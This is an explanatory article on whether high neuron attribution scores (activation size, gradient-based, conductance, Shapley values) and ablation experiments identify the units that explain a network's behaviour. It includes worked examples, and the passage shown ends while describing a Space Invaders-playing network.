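# Do High Attribution Scores Identify the Neurons That Explain a Network's Behaviour?

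## Neurons, attribution scores and ablation

A neural network is a large collection of simple arithmetic units whose weights have been adjusted by training until the network can perform a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows, so researchers look for them afterwards, often by asking which units matter most. Attribution methods give each unit a number, the attribution score, which is meant to measure how much the unit contributes to an output or to performance. Engineers use these scores to decide what they can delete from a network. Researchers also call the highest-scoring units "critical" or "responsible" and attribute the network's behaviour to them. How well a high score supports that explanation depends on which units the researchers scored, how they computed the score, and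 what happened when they removed the units.

### What counts as a neuron

In the plain sense, a neuron is a small function that multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the products. *Compressing What Matters* (2026), a paper on shrinking language models, writes this sum as $y = w^\top x$. A non-linear function usually follows, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The final output is the neuron's activation.

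Image networks mostly consist of convolutional filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of the image, or of the previous layer's output, so each filter produces a map of activations. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call each position in this map a neuron and treat the filter as a group of neurons, whose scores they add up. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, call the filter itself a neuron and count 17,216 of them in Inception-v3, the image classifier they studied.

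Language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) by a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector as it passes through. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer $l$ as two additions:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feed-forward}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

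The attention block consists of several heads. Each head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the current token's stream. The feed-forward block works on each token separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has one vector of weights that turns the stream into an activation, and a second vector that is scaled by this activation and added back to the stream. Because all heads and neurons add to the same stream, it is hard to trace later behaviour back to any one of them, as *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out.

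Some studies identify a feed-forward neuron with its activation, others with a row or column of a weight matrix. For ablation the difference is small, because setting the activation to zero has the same effect as setting to zero the weights that produce it, or the weights that multiply it afterwards, as *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) explains. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, also count rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons, and Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) in effect do the same in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, uses the word only for feed-forward units. By this definition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has 250,880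 neurons and, as a separate and much coarser kind of unit, 336 attention heads, each 128 dimensions wide.

A result about "three neurons" or "half a per cent of neurons" means little unless the reader knows what was counted as a neuron. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) selects the top 0.5 per cent of neurons in a model with eight billion parameters. That comes to 5,529 neurons, so the model has about 1.1 million in total. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters. The second model has nine times as many parameters but a thousand times as many neurons, so the two research groups must be counting different things.

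### Families of score

The scores that require the least computation measure size. Activation size is how strongly a unit responds, averaged over a set of inputs. Weight size is the norm of the unit's weights, which can be computed without running the network. Zhang and colleagues regard activation size as only a first screening, because a later layer may cancel a large activation. Activation size also doesn't show whether a unit raises or lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, though the neuron may well lower the output.

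A more direct score is the drop in the network's output when one unit is removed. To compute it, one runs the network intact, runs it again with the unit's output fixed at some other value, and takes the difference between the network's two outputs. This measurement is causal, but it requires an extra run for every unit on every input.

Activation times gradient is a shortcut to the same quantity. Let $P(u)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer when one holds a neuron's activation at $u$, and let $\bar{u}$ be the activation that the neuron really has. A first-order Taylor expansion, which follows the tangent to $P$ at $\bar{u}$, gives

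$$P(0) \approx P(\bar{u}) + (0 - \bar{u})\,P'(\bar{u}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\bar{u}) - P(0) \approx \bar{u}\,P'(\bar{u}).$$

The left-hand side of the last expression is the true effect of setting the neuron to zero, and the right-hand side is the neuron's activation times its gradient. Yamamoto and colleagues set out this derivation, which is useful in practice because a single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every neuron.

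The estimate is accurate only where $P$ is close to a straight line between zero and $\bar{u}$. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a toy example where it fails. A network computes $y = 2x$ and outputs $z = \min(y, 1)$ (their text prints a maximum, but the argument needs a minimum). At $x = 1$, $y = 2$ and $z = 1$, so setting $y$ to zero would remove the whole output. But $z$ is saturated, meaning that a small change in $y$ doesn't change it, so the gradient and the score are both zero. The estimate can also be far too large. If the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y = 1.1$, setting $y$ to zero removes an output of 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1.

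*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which deals with saturation by adding up gradients at small steps along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input. The resulting scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two inputs, a property called completeness. The method scores inputs such as pixels. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended it to hidden units with conductance, the share of the total that flows through a given unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that conductance is the same as integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer. To calculate it, one multiplies the gradient with respect to the neuron by the change in its activation at each step, and sums the results. In the saturated toy network, the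 gradient is 1 while $y$ rises from 0 to 1 and zero from there to 2, so $y$ correctly gets a conductance of 1.

Completeness guarantees only that the scores in a layer add up to the effect of resetting every neuron in it to its baseline value. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the equality fails when an experimenter resets only some of the neurons, as experimenters normally do.

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total the same in every layer. Its rules depend on the network's architecture. Integrated gradients is guaranteed to give the same scores for two networks that return identical outputs for every possible input. According to *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide to these methods, relevance propagation has no such guarantee.

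The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the change in performance from adding it to a set of other units (its marginal contribution), averaged over all orders of adding the units to the network. It therefore measures the unit's contribution when other units are missing as well as when the network is intact. Computing it requires a measure of performance but no gradient. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to overall accuracy and to a face classifier's unequal treatment of different groups.

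Some scores don't measure a neuron's effect on the output. Qin and colleagues add random noise to the input a hundred times and score each neuron by the average change in its activation. A high score means the neuron is sensitive to the input, but whether anything downstream depends on it has to be tested separately.

### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

To ablate a unit is to remove its influence by fixing its output, without retraining the rest of the network. The output can be fixed at zero, at its average, or at the value it takes on another input, and this choice can affect the result. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes zero ablation for feed-forward neurons. Ghorbani and Zou use the average, so that later layers still receive a signal with its usual mean. The single ablation effect is the change in behaviour when one unit is ablated and all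 others are left intact. The group ablation effect is the change when a set of units is ablated together, and it cannot in general be worked out from the single effects of the units in the set.

A unit or a set of units is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. If either of two neurons can do a job, neither is necessary, but the pair is. A set is sufficient for an effect if intervening on that set alone produces the effect. The two are easy to confuse in ablation experiments. If a model breaks down when some neurons are ablated, those neurons were necessary for what it used to do, and ablating them was sufficient for the breakdown. This does not show that the neurons were sufficient for the behaviour, which may have needed thousands of other units as well.

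Breakdown in language models is often measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token (lower is better). Qin and colleagues define critical neurons as the smallest set whose removal makes perplexity at least ten times worse. They search for this set by going down their ranking one neuron at a time, so "smallest" means the fewest neurons counted from the top of the ranking. "Critical" describes the set as a whole, and removing one member alone may do little damage. Perplexity is also no substitute for accuracy on a task. When Mishra pruned attention heads from a seven-billion-parameter model using two different rankings, one ranking gave accuracy about 20 points lower than the other but a slightly better loss on the reasoning text, the loss from which perplexity is calculated. With only three runs, though, the accuracy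 gap is not statistically reliable.

### The usual recipe, and three claims

Most studies of important neurons score the neurons, ablate the top $k$, observe a drop in performance, and call those neurons responsible for the behaviour. Some choose $k$ by the outcome. For example, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) raises $k$ until the model collapses. A large enough $k$ will always cause collapse, so the finding is how few neurons it takes.

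In a recent example, Onami and colleagues tested whether language models have neurons for legal reasoning, using seven open-weight models and seven tasks, three of them legal. For each task, they scored each neuron by its activation times gradient, averaged over training questions. They then set the top 0.5 per cent of neurons to zero and ran the model on separate test questions. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random neurons. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on a Chinese legal benchmark fell from 64.5 per cent to zero with the selected neurons zeroed, and to 59.9 per cent with random neurons zeroed. On grade-school mathematics, it fell from 80.1 per cent to 0.8 per cent with the selected neurons zeroed, and to 74.9 per cent with random ones. They conclude that the models contain neurons responsible for reasoning in particular domains.

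The gap between selected and random neurons is large and hard to explain by chance. In the same experiment, however, ablating random neurons sometimes had large effects too. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 35.0 to 9.8 per cent on a Swiss law examination and raised GPT-OSS-20B's from 20.0 to 46.6 per cent on another legal test. Ablating only the 100 highest-scoring neurons did little, and performance clearly declined somewhere between the top 100 and the top 1,000. In the two Qwen3 models, zeroing the neurons selected for one task drove scores on nearly all the tasks towards zero. The damage became specific to one task only after Onami and colleagues excluded the neurons that ranked high on all seven.

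Qwen3-8B scored 0.0 after the ablation on PIQA, one of the tasks. PIQA asks about everyday physics and offers two answers per question, so a model that had only lost its knowledge of physics would guess right about half of the time. Most likely, Qwen3-8B had stopped producing answers in a form that the marking program accepts. Removing those neurons had a real effect, but the score hardly shows that they hold knowledge of physics.

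A study of this kind can support three claims: that the neurons have high attribution scores, that removing them changes the network's behaviour, and that they explain the mechanism. Each claim needs its own evidence, but authors often move from one to the next without saying so.

A claim that a neuron has a high attribution score is about the result of a calculation on particular data. Supporting it requires the calculation and some evidence that the same neurons would score highest on another sample of data.

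Showing that removing neurons changes behaviour requires an ablation and a comparison, and the choice of comparison limits what can be claimed. Cui and colleagues zeroed a set of weight-matrix rows and columns shared by text models and vision-language models. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test fell to zero in three models, while zeroing random sets of the same size from the same layers and modules reduced it less. They call the neurons "both necessary and specific" to inference. The comparison with random sets supports "necessary", but only for the set as a whole. Supporting "specific" requires a different comparison, with tasks that don't need such inference and on which the models should still perform well after the same ablation.

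An explanation of the mechanism has to state what the neurons compute and how their outputs combine to produce the behaviour, well enough to predict the result of an untried intervention. Yamamoto and colleagues took a step towards this. Ablating the neurons they identified for cultural knowledge in Gemma-3-12B cut accuracy on a cultural test from 64.2 to 37.9 per cent, but lowered the score on a reading task that needs little such knowledge by less than three points. Ablating randomly drawn neurons left accuracy on the cultural test at 63.6 per cent, on average over ten draws. They then examined separately what the neurons encode. The top-scoring one, a dimension of an attention query, had a positive score on only 29 per cent of the questions, spread over many countries and topics. They infer that it carries particular pieces of cultural knowledge rather than a general signal that the question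 is about culture. The inference is reasonable, but it still rests on attribution scores, and it does not let anyone predict what the neuron will do on a new question.

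## Computing a neuron's Shapley score

The Shapley score takes more computation than the other scores described above, because it depends on how the network performs with many different sets of units removed. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which a group of players earns something together and has to divide it. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* gives the example of people who share an office and its energy bill. An equal split would be unfair to someone who uses no energy. In a neural network, the units are the players, and the network's performance is divided among them.

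### The formula and its axioms

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units. For any coalition $S$, let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when the units in $S$ are intact and all the others are ablated. Now start from the fully ablated network and restore the units one at a time in some order $\pi$. If $P_i^\pi$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$, the marginal contribution of $i$ in this order is $V(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(P_i^\pi)$. The Shapley score is the average over all $n!$ orders:

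$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[V(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(P_i^\pi)\right].$$

Many orders put the same units before $i$, in a different sequence. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the units of $S$ before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the rest after it, so one can also write the score as a sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\right].$$

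This is the only formula that satisfies the following four axioms. A unit gets a score of zero if adding it to a coalition never changes performance. Two units get equal scores if replacing one with the other never changes a coalition's performance. If performance is the sum of two measures, a unit's score is the sum of its scores on each. The scores of all units add up to $V(N) - V(\emptyset)$, the performance of the intact network minus that of the network with every unit ablated.

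The scores add up to $V(N) - V(\emptyset)$ because, in any single order, the marginal contributions are the steps from $V(\emptyset)$ to $V(N)$. Ghorbani and Zou give the total as $V(N)$, which is correct only when the empty network scores zero. The difference is negligible for a classifier with a thousand categories, but they also scored the filters of SqueezeNet, a smaller network that they trained to tell men from women in photographs. With every filter fixed at its average, the output no longer depends on the photograph, so the network always gives the same answer. The two classes make up about 40 and 60 per cent of the test set, so that answer is right about 40 or 60 per cent of the time. The intact network reaches 98 per cent, so the filters' scores add up to only about 58 or 38 percentage points.

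Accuracy satisfies the axiom about the total, even though restoring a unit can make a network worse. The changes in accuracy still add up to the total when some are negative, and the only consequence is that some units can get negative scores. Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, are therefore wrong to suggest that these decreases may break the axiom.

Ghorbani and Zou's proof that the formula is unique also gives a way to calculate scores. It uses a simple performance measure, $w_R$, which equals 1 if every unit in a set $R$ is intact and 0 otherwise. Units outside $R$ never change this measure, so they score 0, while units in $R$ are interchangeable, so each scores $1/|R|$. Any performance measure $V$ is a weighted sum of such measures, so by additivity a unit's score for $V$ is the same weighted sum of its scores for the simple measures.

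The single ablation effect, $V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$, satisfies the other three axioms but not the one about the total. Suppose a network works as long as either of two neurons is intact. Ablating only one of them does no harm, so both single effects are zero, although the pair accounts for everything the network does. The Shapley scores must add up to the total, so by symmetry each neuron gets half.

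### Three neurons in six orders

Consider a network of three neurons, A, B and C. Its performance is 1 when C and at least one of A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise. The neurons can be added in six possible orders, and in each order exactly one neuron raises the performance from 0 to 1.

| Order of restoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
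| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The simple measures give the same result. Here $V = w_{AC} + w_{BC} - w_{ABC}$, where the last term corrects for counting the intact network twice. C's score is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, and A and B each score $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$.

C scores only two thirds, even though nothing works without it, because it is added first in two of the orders and has nothing to combine with yet. A has a positive score even though the intact network works without it. *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* treats this second result as a defect, arguing that the averaging gives redundant parameters too much weight. It proposes that a better guide for pruning would be how fast a parameter's marginal contribution shrinks as others are added. The complaint is fair for pruning, since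 either A or B could be removed without loss, but scoring both zero would be worse for finding out which units can do the job.

### An average over coalition sizes

The weights in the formula have a simple structure. In a random order, unit $i$ is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ counts equally. If $D_i(s)$ is the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all coalitions of $s$ other units, then

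$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1} D_i(s).$$

For neuron C in the example, the three terms are 0, 1 and 1. For A they are 0, one half and 0.

The last term, $D_i(n-1)$, is the single ablation effect, which is the effect of removing the unit from the intact network. Its weight is $1/n$, which is one third in the toy network and one in 17,216 in Inception-v3. The other terms measure the effect of removing the unit from networks already missing between one and all of the other units. A high score therefore doesn't imply that removing the unit from the intact network would have a large effect.

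### From brain lesions to image filters

Neuroscientists used the Shapley value on networks before machine-learning researchers did, because single lesions were hard to interpret. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, describe cases where damage to a brain region impairs a function but doesn't show that the region contributes to it. In the Sprague effect, damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and further damage to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can partly restore it. Zavaglia and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, one can infer a region's true contribution only from all combinations of intact and injured regions.

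Keinan et al. (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, turned this idea into a method called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, and tested it on a model of a neural system and on data from experiments that reversibly switched off brain regions. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* states the observation behind the method: an experiment that damages different subsets of a system's elements and measures the system's performance each time is already a coalitional game, with the intact elements as the coalition. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006), in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, applied the method to artificial neural networks that control evolved simulated agents.

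Missing data are a serious obstacle in studies of patients. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which makes $2^8 = 256$ possible patterns of damage, but their 148 stroke patients had only 77 of these patterns in the left hemisphere and 72 in the right. They trained a statistical model on the observed patterns and used its predictions to fill in all 256, so their scores depend partly on the accuracy of those predictions. For larger systems, they recommend sampling orders at random, which they consider suitable for up to about 100 elements.

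In an artificial network, a researcher can ablate any set of units and measure the result, so there is no need to predict the missing patterns. The difficulty is the number of sets. Researchers separately took up the idea for pruning networks. According to Ghorbani and Zou, work from 2018 computed Shapley values of neurons in fairly small models for this purpose. Adamczewski and Park ranked the filters of convolutional networks one layer at a time, by accuracy on validation images. To reduce the computation, they proposed either sampling or computing the score only from coalitions of up to $k$ filters, assuming that larger coalitions add less information.

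Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* applied the method to Inception-v3, a large image network, and scored the filters of all its layers together. The paper doesn't cite the work on brain lesions. It reported that removing only 30 filters reduced the network's accuracy to chance, and that result made the method well known.

### The 2020 algorithm, step by step

Inception-v3 has $2^{17{,}216}$ coalitions of filters, a number with more than 5,000 digits, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the scores using an algorithm that combines sampling with two shortcuts.

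The algorithm draws a random order of all the filters and a random batch of 128 images. It measures the intact network's accuracy on this batch, then ablates the filters one by one in the chosen order, measuring accuracy after each removal. The drop in accuracy at each step is the removed filter's marginal contribution to the filters still intact. Removing filters from the full network gives the same steps as restoring them in the reverse order, so the average of a filter's contributions over many random orders converges on its Shapley score.

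The first shortcut is early truncation. When accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm stops measuring and records a contribution of zero for every filter left in the order. For Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou give this threshold as 20 per cent in one appendix and 10 per cent in another. For SqueezeNet it is 60 per cent, the accuracy from always predicting the more common class.

The other shortcut decides which filters need more sampling. Ghorbani and Zou wanted the 100 highest-scoring filters and had no need for exact values of the others. They treated the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. For each filter the algorithm keeps a running mean and variance of its contributions, and calculates an interval around the mean from the empirical Bernstein bound. After $t$ samples, the true score lies with probability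 at least $1-\delta$ within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}}{t}} + \frac{7R}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{t-1}$$

of the mean, where $R$ is the range of possible contributions. They set $R = 1$, so that one removal could in principle change accuracy by 100 points. If a filter's interval lies entirely above or below the hundredth-largest estimate, the algorithm stops sampling it. Sampling continues for filters whose intervals still contain that estimate, and the run ends when none are left, give or take a tolerance of 0.0001.

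Ghorbani and Zou compared the bandit step with plain sampling on SqueezeNet's 2,976 filters. It needed 8.7 per cent as many samples, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling. Truncation gave roughly another tenfold saving. Other researchers have since refined the search for the top $k$. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) describes a method that, in each round, samples one player from the current top $k$ and one from outside it, choosing the pair whose intervals overlap most.

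For Inception-v3, the computation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report that it used 3,000 orders and about 45 million forward passes, but the number of passes doesn't follow from the other details they give. They say that most orders ended after fewer than 1,500 removals, which makes at most about 4.5 million measurements. Each measurement covers 128 images, so counting every image separately gives a total nearer 580 million.

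The run on Inception-v3 must have stopped on a looser criterion than the published one, because 3,000 orders are too few to meet it. The interval of the hundredth filter always contains its own estimate, so under the published rule this filter stays undecided until the half-width of its interval shrinks to the tolerance of 0.0001. The second term of the bound doesn't depend on the data. With $\delta = 0.1$, the value in Ghorbani and Zou's appendix, this term is still 0.0023 after 3,000 orders, and it would take about 70,000 to reach the tolerance. The looser criterion may not have spoiled the ranking, because the bounds are pessimistic, as Ghorbani and Zou note, and filters far above the cut-off are easy to identify. However, the statistical guarantee doesn't hold for filters close to rank 100.

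### What truncation leaves in the score

Truncation saves computation on the grounds that removing one more filter from a network that has already failed changes little, but it leaves out more the earlier the network fails. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from Inception-v3 in 100 random orders and found that losing about 10 per cent of them was enough to break it. Roughly nine tenths of the positions in each order therefore count as zero.

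The network breaks after 1,500 of its 17,216 filters are removed, a fraction $p$ of about 0.087. A filter's score is close to $p$ times the average damage from removing it before that point. If removing a filter lowered accuracy by ten points at every stage before the network broke, its score would be less than one point. In effect, the score measures the damage from removing a filter when the network has already lost up to a tenth of the others.

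This happens mostly because the network is fragile. An exact Shapley calculation would also find contributions near zero in the other nine tenths of each order, since accuracy there is already close to its minimum. Truncation discards only the remaining decline from the threshold to the accuracy of the empty network. The score is usually described as a unit's contribution averaged over coalitions of every size, but in a network this fragile it mostly reflects the unit's contribution to the largest coalitions.

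This affects units with backups most. Suppose a filter is irreplaceable, and removing it lowers performance by $d$ points whenever the network still works. It is removed while the network still works in a fraction $p$ of orders, so its score is $pd$. Suppose another filter does equally important work but has one exact backup. Removing it lowers performance by $d$ points only if the backup has already been removed and the network still works. This happens in a fraction $p^2/2$ of orders, so its score is $p^2d/2$, which is $p/2$ times the irreplaceable filter's score. If the network never broke down, $p$ would be 1 and the filter with a backup would get half the score of the irreplaceable one. With $p = 0.087$, it gets about 4 per cent. A main argument for the Shapley value over single ablation is that it gives credit to redundant units, but in Inception-v3 it gives them very little.

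SqueezeNet breaks after losing about a fifth of its filters, so its scores average over a wider range of damage than Inception-v3's do. Adamczewski and Park's shortcut instead keeps the small coalitions and drops the large ones. This may suit their purpose, since they ablate filters in only one layer at a time, but applied to all of Inception-v3 it would keep only coalitions in which the network no longer works.

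### Conductance: a different target at a lower cost

Ghorbani and Zou compared their method with conductance, the gradient-based score of Dhamdhere and colleagues. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' image experiments, conductance divides up the score of the label the network ranks highest for an image, whether or not that label is correct. A filter that pushes the network towards a confident mistake can therefore have high conductance. Neuron Shapley with accuracy as $V$ instead divides up the network's accuracy over a whole dataset. Because Neuron Shapley needs no gradient, it also works for measures such as how often an attacker fools the network.

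Conductance distributes the full change in output within every layer, whereas the Shapley score distributes one total over the units of all layers. In a chain of three layers with one neuron each, where the output depends on all three neurons, each neuron's conductance equals the whole change because everything flows through it, but its Shapley score is only one third of the total. Ghorbani and Zou criticise conductance for capturing interactions only between neurons in nearby layers.

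Ghorbani and Zou report that conductance took 19 hours on the same cluster and about 46 million gradient computations, and they say the two methods need similar amounts of computation. That is true of the implementation they used, which handled each filter separately. But Shrikumar and colleagues proved that conductance equals integrated gradients on the hidden layer, so one backward pass per image and step can cover all units together. With Ghorbani and Zou's settings of 100 images and 50 steps, 5,000 passes would be enough. The Shapley score has no comparable shortcut, because each coalition is a different network that has to be run separately.

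### Estimates for language models

With few enough units, sampling is unnecessary. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 1,024 coalitions of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Doing this with five different samples of prompts took 21 minutes on one processor. Measuring every coalition also makes it possible to work out how heads combine. The paper reports three heads that contribute substantially in pairs but aren't picked out by activation patching, which replaces a unit's output with its value from another input. However, the other 134 of the model's 144 heads stayed in place throughout, so the scores describe contributions within a hand-picked group and not within the whole model.

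The number of coalitions doubles with each extra unit. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) treats whole transformer layers as the players and uses the reciprocal of perplexity as $V$. It calculates that exact scores for 32 layers would require $32 \times 2^{32}$ evaluations, about 137 billion. Reusing each coalition's value for every layer would cut this to 4.3 billion, which is still far too many.

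A common compromise is to score attention heads. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2023) used Shapley scores to find heads in multilingual models that interfere with a particular language. Pruning these heads improved performance in that language. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva scored the heads of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on grammatical constructions such as the agreement between a reflexive pronoun and the word it refers to.

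*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) also scores heads, but keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs. In the notation of the uniqueness proof, it drops every $w_R$ with three or more units in $R$. In the three-neuron example, this would remove $-w_{ABC}$, leaving A and B with a score of one half each and C with 1. The ranking would stay the same, but the redundant neurons' scores would triple and the total would double. The paper justifies the shortcut for systems whose higher-order terms are weak or mostly redundant, but it also reports negative terms for triples of heads, and dropping a negative triple term causes the error in the three-neuron example. The shortcut may not be necessary at this scale, since the twelve heads in one layer of GPT-2 form only 4,096 coalitions. Measuring them all would take about an hour and a half at the speed of the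 ten-head experiment.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies the lesion method to current networks. It uses additivity to give each unit a separate value for each pixel, token or other element of the output, instead of one overall score. The largest language model it tests is Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral has 256 experts in all, so going through them once in random order takes about 256 evaluations.

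Single neurons are far more numerous. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Mishra studied has 250,880, so without truncation, one pass through them in a random order would take nearly a thousand times as many evaluations. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the 2020 combination of random orders and bandit sampling to rank neurons in networks that learn one task after another. Nobody appears to have published Shapley estimates from sampled orders for every neuron of a large language model.

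Researchers who want Shapley scores for larger sets of units have therefore looked for ways to avoid running the coalitions. *SHAPE* (2026), a method for pruning experts, counts how often the router selects each combination of experts and divides the credit for a combination equally among its members. It also takes into account how often an expert's usual partners work without it. The paper states that it doesn't aim to recover the exact Shapley value. Because its scores come from routing frequencies rather than ablations, they show which experts the router uses together but are only indirect evidence of what would happen if one were missing.

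*MODEL SHAPLEY* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores individual parameters. It approximates the effect of removing them with a second-order expansion, which adds curvature to the linear estimate used in activation times gradient, and it needs only a single backward pass. The method is therefore practical for a large model and accounts for some interactions between parameters. But the expansion describes the network near its trained weights. At least half of the parameters are missing in half of the coalition sizes in the Shapley average, and there is little reason to expect slopes and curvature measured at the intact network to predict how it performs with so many parameters removed.

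## Does a high score mean that removing the neuron changes behaviour?

A high score does not by itself mean that removing the neuron changes behaviour. A Shapley score averages many contributions, and the effect of removing only that neuron is just one of them, so the network may run just as well without a high-scoring neuron or fail without one whose score is zero.

### Three games with two neurons

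Two neurons, A and B, can be added in only two orders, so A's score is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\left[V(\{A\}) - V(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac12\left[V(\{A,B\}) - V(\{B\})\right].$$

The left bracket is what A adds to a network in which nothing else works. The right bracket is A's single ablation effect. The table gives both measures for three possible networks. A and B are interchangeable in each network, so their values are the same.

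| Performance is 1 when | Neither intact | Only one intact | Both intact | Shapley score of each | Cost of removing either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both are intact | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| at least one is intact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| both or neither are intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The discussion of the axioms used the example of a network in which either neuron is enough. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same game, with whole AI models as the players, to prove that Shapley values can't detect redundancy. Comparing this network with the one that needs both neurons strengthens the point, because a neuron can score one half whether or not removing it changes the network's behaviour.

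The both-or-neither network shows the opposite problem. Removing either neuron eliminates the network's performance, yet both score zero, because adding A alone lowers performance as much as adding it alongside B raises it. Ghorbani and Zou describe such a pair, which helps when both neurons are present or absent and harms when only one is present, as a simple example of how the Shapley formula accounts for interactions. The formula includes all of these cases, but averaging them cancels the interaction, so a list of top-scoring neurons would leave out both neurons.

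Interpretability researchers often run tests that correspond to the two brackets and report them separately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these tests noising and denoising. Noising puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the original prompt, to find which activations the model needs to maintain its behaviour. Denoising puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the corrupted one, to find which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. If a model needs both of two components, noising just one has an effect, but denoising just one does not. If either component is enough on its own, denoising just one has an effect, but noising just one does not.

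For two neurons in the same layer, denoising measures the left bracket and noising measures the right, with corrupted activations in place of ablated ones. Denoising and noising give 0 and 1 respectively if the network needs both neurons, 1 and 0 if either is enough, and −1 and 1 in the both-or-neither network. Reported separately, the two values distinguish all three networks. The correspondence doesn't hold for neurons in successive layers, because the later neuron's restored activation already includes the earlier neuron's effect on it.

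### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with Shapley scores in a small network trained to play the arcade game Space Invaders. A separate network compresses each frame to six numbers, and the playing network receives the numbers for two frames. It has 51 connections and 19 neurons: twelve inputs, six outputs (one for each action), and one other neuron. An evolutionary algorithm that could add and remove neurons and connections produced its wiring.

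The network averages 337 points, compared with 148 for a player that acts at random and 1,652 for a human. When Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise or shuffled its weights, its average fell to 175 or less, so it had learnt something about the game.

They lesioned each neuron individually by disabling all of its connections, then lesioned each connection individually. After each lesion, the network played 512 rounds of 16 games. To estimate Shapley scores, they sampled 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 combinations of lesions. The single lesions cover every neuron and connection, but the combined lesions are only a sample, since the 19 neurons alone have 524,288 possible combinations.

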